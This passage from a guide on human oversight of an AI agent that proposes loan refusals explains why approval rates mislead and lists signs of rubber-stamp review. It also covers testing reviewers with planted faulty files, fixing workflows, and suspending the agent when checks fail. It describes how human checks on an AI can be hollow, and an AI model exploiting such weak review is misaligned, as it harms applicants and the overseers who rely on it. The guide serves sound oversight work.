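| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong requests stopped | Correct requests stopped |
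|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| Catches half of the wrong requests | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one in fifty at random | 98% | Usually none | About 20 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate. If the lender required reviewers to reject at least 2% of requests, a busy reviewer could meet the target by rejecting files at random, which would delay 20 correct decisions without protecting anyone.

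Approval rates are more useful for noticing a change. If the team's rate rises from 98% to 100% in the week after the lender introduces a new screen, either the agent has improved or the screen has made mistakes harder to see. The lender can find out which by planting a few files with known mistakes.

### Signs of empty review

Ordinary records can also suggest that reviewers are approving requests without reading them, but each sign may have an innocent explanation.

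| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Very short decision times | One fact settles the case, such as an applicant aged 17 | Whether the reviewer opened the document that shows it |
| No reasons given | The form accepts a blank, or lost the text | Whether the reviewer can explain a few recent cases |
| The same reason every time | Most applicants do fail for that reason | Whether the reason fits a sample of files |
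| Unopened documents | The reviewer saw the same facts on the summary screen | Whether the summary came from the lender's records or from the agent |
| Many decisions just before the end of a shift | She reads files all day and records her decisions together | When she opened each file |
| No reversals on appeal | The refusals were right, or hardly anyone appealed | What a person who hasn't seen the first decision would decide |

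Doctors at Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. If they were supposed to read the patient's history, there is no innocent explanation for that speed.

Less extreme signs are only a reason to look further, because a fast reviewer may know the work well and a slow one may be reading the wrong pages. Planted files can show who is reviewing properly, if the lender compares enough cases to rule out luck.

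### What to change when the test fails

If the lender's reviewers caught only 8 of the 20 files containing someone else's debt, the lender should start by examining the records of the 12 they missed, because the right change depends on what went wrong.

If the reviewers never opened the credit report, they may have too many files or trust the agent too much. The lender can give them fewer files a day and have them enter the total debt before the agent's figure appears. If they opened the report and still missed the mistake, the page may not show whose debt it is. The lender can display the name and date of birth beside each debt and have software flag any debt where these don't match the applicant's. If they noticed the mistake but approved the refusal, they may fear the consequences of slowing the queue, and their manager has to remove that pressure.

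The lender also has to deal with past decisions. It can search its sign-off records for refusals in which a debt belonged to someone with a different name or date of birth, and reopen those applications. Until it has fixed the problem, an experienced colleague should check the debts in every proposed refusal. No law sets a minimum catch rate, but a lender that knew its reviewers missed most of these mistakes and carried on would struggle to call their involvement meaningful. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a firm that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's rights must generally suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

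The lender then tests again with 20 new files, since reviewers may remember the old ones. If the reviewers catch 16, the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

If they still catch only eight, the lender should stop the agent from proposing refusals and have staff assess those applications from the original documents, which the agent could still collect. Staff would spend 25 minutes on each application instead of ten, so a hundred applications a day would cost £1,250 instead of £500.
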